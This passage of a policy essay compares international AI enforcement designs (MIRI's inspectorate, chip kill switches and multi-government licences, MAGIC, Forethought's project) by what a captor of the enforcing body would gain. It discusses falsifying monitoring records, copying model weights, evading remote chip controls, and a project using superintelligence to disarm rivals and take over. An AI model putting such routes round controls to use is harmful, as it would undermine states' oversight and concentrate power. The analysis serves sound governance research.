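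States would also have to notice in time that the enforcing body had been captured. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, a 70% chance that the switches then work, and, if the switches fail, a 30% chance that somebody attacks successfully. The chance of stopping the captor is 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 47%. Perfect switches would raise it only to 60%, while a 90% chance of noticing in time would raise it to 71%.

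The strategy is weakest here, because the organisation would do most of the monitoring. It would record every exchange between its AI systems and the outside world, and a captor could falsify those records. The national officials stationed at the sites would be the main independent source of warning, so they would need raw data and their own way of reporting home. Even a prompt shutdown might come too late if the captor had already copied the model's weights to another site.

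### Missiles as the last check

States could attack a site from outside without a vote or a working link to the chips, so a captor could not prevent an attack by controlling the organisation. Whether states would dare to attack depends on the site's location. The strategy starts with existing training centres, and many of the largest are in the United States. If the American government seized one in Texas, American nuclear weapons would protect the site. Building in a desert would reduce the number of deaths, but a strike would still be an attack on American soil.

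The same weapons would also protect a state that broke the rules. The author urges France and Britain to make their nuclear forces harder to destroy, so they could resist a state or an organisation with superior AI. This would also make it more dangerous to enforce the rules against France or Britain. Leaving the weapons with states avoids creating an international force so strong that no one could regain control of it, but it doesn't make a nuclear-armed violator easier to stop.

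The author replies that a missile strike would come only after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage had failed, and that it would not necessarily provoke nuclear retaliation. Ukraine's strikes on Russia are cited as evidence for the second point. The author expects a country with human-level AI to need more than three to five years to make a rival's nuclear forces ineffective, which would leave the rival time to act.

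That estimate may be right, but it is in tension with another part of the plan. The organisation would use its most advanced AI to speed up defensive military technology, which might include better ways to shoot down missiles. If this succeeded and a captor controlled the results, states would lose their last check on him. The author admits being unsure whether the approach as a whole would do more good than harm.

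The claim that the arrangement survives capture is therefore most plausible when the site is in a country without nuclear weapons and the captor acts openly and early. It is least plausible when a nuclear-armed host seizes the site, or when insiders take over so quietly that nobody uses the switch.

### Switches and licences without a central owner

The mutual switches, chip licences and foreign data centres that Scher and colleagues suggest for making withdrawal harder would also let states disable each other's chips without a central organisation that could be captured. For example, the United States and China could hold switches to each other's clusters. A country that fires missiles first may destroy the weapons that would have been used to retaliate, but a government whose chips have been disabled can still send the signal that disables the other side's. Neither country would therefore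 gain by using its switch first unless it had secretly disabled the switches on its own territory. Regular tests would matter here too, although nobody can fully test a switch that permanently destroys the chip. The arrangement would also protect only the two founders, because other countries, such as Brazil, would have no switch.

Finke thinks the situation would be more favourable if signatories held keys to each other's AI infrastructure. He plans for a world without such keys, where he thinks a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

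Who can stop licensed chips depends on who must sign the licences. If the enforcing body signs alone, whoever captures it can stop every licensed chip in the world. If the United States and China must both sign, either can shut down a Brazilian hospital's AI by refusing. If licences need signatures from any four of seven governments, a group of three can neither stop the chips nor license banned work by themselves. But if three governments learned of a violation and the other four did not believe them, the chips would keep running.

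The hardware for controlling chips remotely is not ready. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get round such controls on chips that inspectors had not located, for instance by refusing to update the software. They want the chips found and put under physical inspection first.

Limiting interconnects, the links between chips, would be a milder control than a kill switch. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while using a finished model requires far fewer. Slow links between groups of chips could therefore make large training runs impractical and still let a hospital use its AI. Because the limit would always be in force, nobody could threaten to switch off the hospital's AI. But developers are looking for ways to train over slow links, so the limit would keep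 working only if the research ban held.

Placing data centres in third countries needs no new hardware, only a host willing to cut the power. The host would have to be able to refuse a great power that wanted its chips left running, and few small countries could do that for long. If both founders owned data centres there, each might help the host resist the other.

### Whether the enforcer may hold advanced AI

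MIRI's technical body would test models that members declared but would not develop any. Other proposals would make the international body the only lawful developer of advanced AI, an arrangement whose appeal is partly political. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which traces such monopolies to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans, suggests that channelling AI development may be more feasible than restricting it.

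Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one secure facility, perhaps in Singapore, and a worldwide moratorium for everyone else. They suggested limiting outsiders to 10^24 FLOP, the figure MIRI later chose. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and look for designs whose behaviour scientists could predict and limit. It would build stronger systems only after showing that the existing ones were safe. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines.

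The facility would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for revealing secrets. These rules would help prevent the theft of a model, but they would also make a capture easier to hide. If the director gave a system a secret loyalty and only five people knew what the system was for, the threat of prison might keep those five from reporting it, and nobody else would know enough to do so. *Taking control* (2023) promises that the consortium would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI, but the overseers would need access to the work that the security rules hide.

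Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside how to enforce the moratorium. They expect that governments will make cloud companies block large training runs and will restrict chip exports to countries that stay out. A country with its own chips and data centres could ignore both measures, so the consortium would still need to rely on some country's air force or saboteurs.

Another objection to letting any enforcer train what it forbids is that a consortium building powerful AI, even for good purposes, would make its own policing harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that once a catastrophically dangerous system exists, governments have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, because a stolen copy can do harm on far fewer chips than training requires. Not training the system would be much cheaper than this monitoring.

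### When a monopoly becomes a world government

A successful monopoly might come to govern the world without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how this could happen.

The argument assumes that developers can make AI do what they intend. Someone must then decide whom the first human-level system will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would also control every later system that the first one helped to build. If AI systems took over AI research and improved each other rapidly, the project could soon have superintelligence while everyone else was far behind. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone from starting a rival project. Nobody could then force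 the project to hand power back, though it could choose to.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long that pace lasts and how much the project can do without outside suppliers. If progress is slow, or the project needs new chips from a country that can refuse to sell them, other governments have time and leverage. Forethought claims that nobody can rule out the dangerous scenario, but does not claim to know which scenario will occur.

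Ownership also affects how easily states can restrain the enforcing body. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government can watch it and seize it. A single government's project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or cut off its supply of chipmaking equipment. A multilateral project would be the hardest for outsiders to restrain, because it would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer strong countries outside to object.

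Forethought nevertheless prefers a multilateral project, because the member governments could restrain one another if one of them turned authoritarian. This would replace outside checks with checks among the members, which would work well if the members stayed independent of each other but would leave excluded countries worse off. The note therefore recommends giving those countries large benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty. Without these, they would have more reason to steal the model or attack the project.

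A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes internal checks. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Half the computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt its models' weights and split the key among the founders, at least six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These measures are meant mainly to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once the AI is ready.

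Splitting the key protects a model better in storage than in use. The computers have to decrypt the model to run it, and whoever physically controls them could copy it then. Special hardware can make copying difficult, but the United States would control half the machines and have the most expert engineers.

The voting rules would also protect outsiders less than they seem to. The United States would have 52% of the shares, enough for everyday decisions. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds. But companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, and those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of them and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to make major decisions alone. The note's summary also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but its draft treaty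 text leaves that condition out.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between companies and governments that might reduce the number of leading AI projects from about four to one. It acknowledges that this would concentrate power and calls for strong oversight, for example by Congress and the courts. Such oversight could protect Americans from misuse, but it may protect people in other countries less, because they cannot vote for Congress.

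### Giving the enforcing body less to capture

The designs differ most in what a captor would get.

| Design | What a captor gains | How the design stops a violator |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's inspectorate | The power to certify falsely, and a map of the world's chips | It reports the violation, and member states act |
| Chip licences signed by several governments | One signature, which can stop or license nothing by itself | The governments let the licences lapse |
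| The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Most of the world's advanced chips and the best AI, unless states can switch them off | It cuts off models and computing power, and states can attack |
| MAGIC or Forethought's project | The only advanced AI in the world | It relies on members to block rival projects, and can exclude violators from its benefits |

MIRI's inspectorate and the multi-party licensing system would be the least dangerous if captured. Someone who controlled the inspectorate could protect a violator or frame an innocent state, which is serious, but could not use inspection reports to rule anyone. The licensing system has more power because it can stop chips directly, but it is still fairly safe because controlling licences doesn't enable anyone to train a model or fly an aircraft.

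Both designs give up enforcement power. The inspectorate could do little if the United States and China refused to act, and licences could not stop older chips from running. Neither design would have a superior AI to defend the world if a violator succeeded.

The best argument for a monopoly is the lead it would give an international organisation over violators. If the organisation had 100 times a violator's computing power, the violator would need about four years to match what the organisation could already train, at the rate of algorithmic progress MIRI uses. But that lead helps only if the organisation can control its own AI. A violator four years behind could also still build something fatal, and the organisation's more powerful system might not protect against it. A small inspectorate with old, well-understood software is the better choice for preventing superintelligence, provided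 that the states behind it are willing to act.

MIRI's draft only postpones the question of a monopoly, because Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. Finke warns that such a project could become powerful relative to any single signatory, so governments might never agree to create it. If the treaty required a particular country to take part in the project, that country could keep the ban in force for everyone by staying out.
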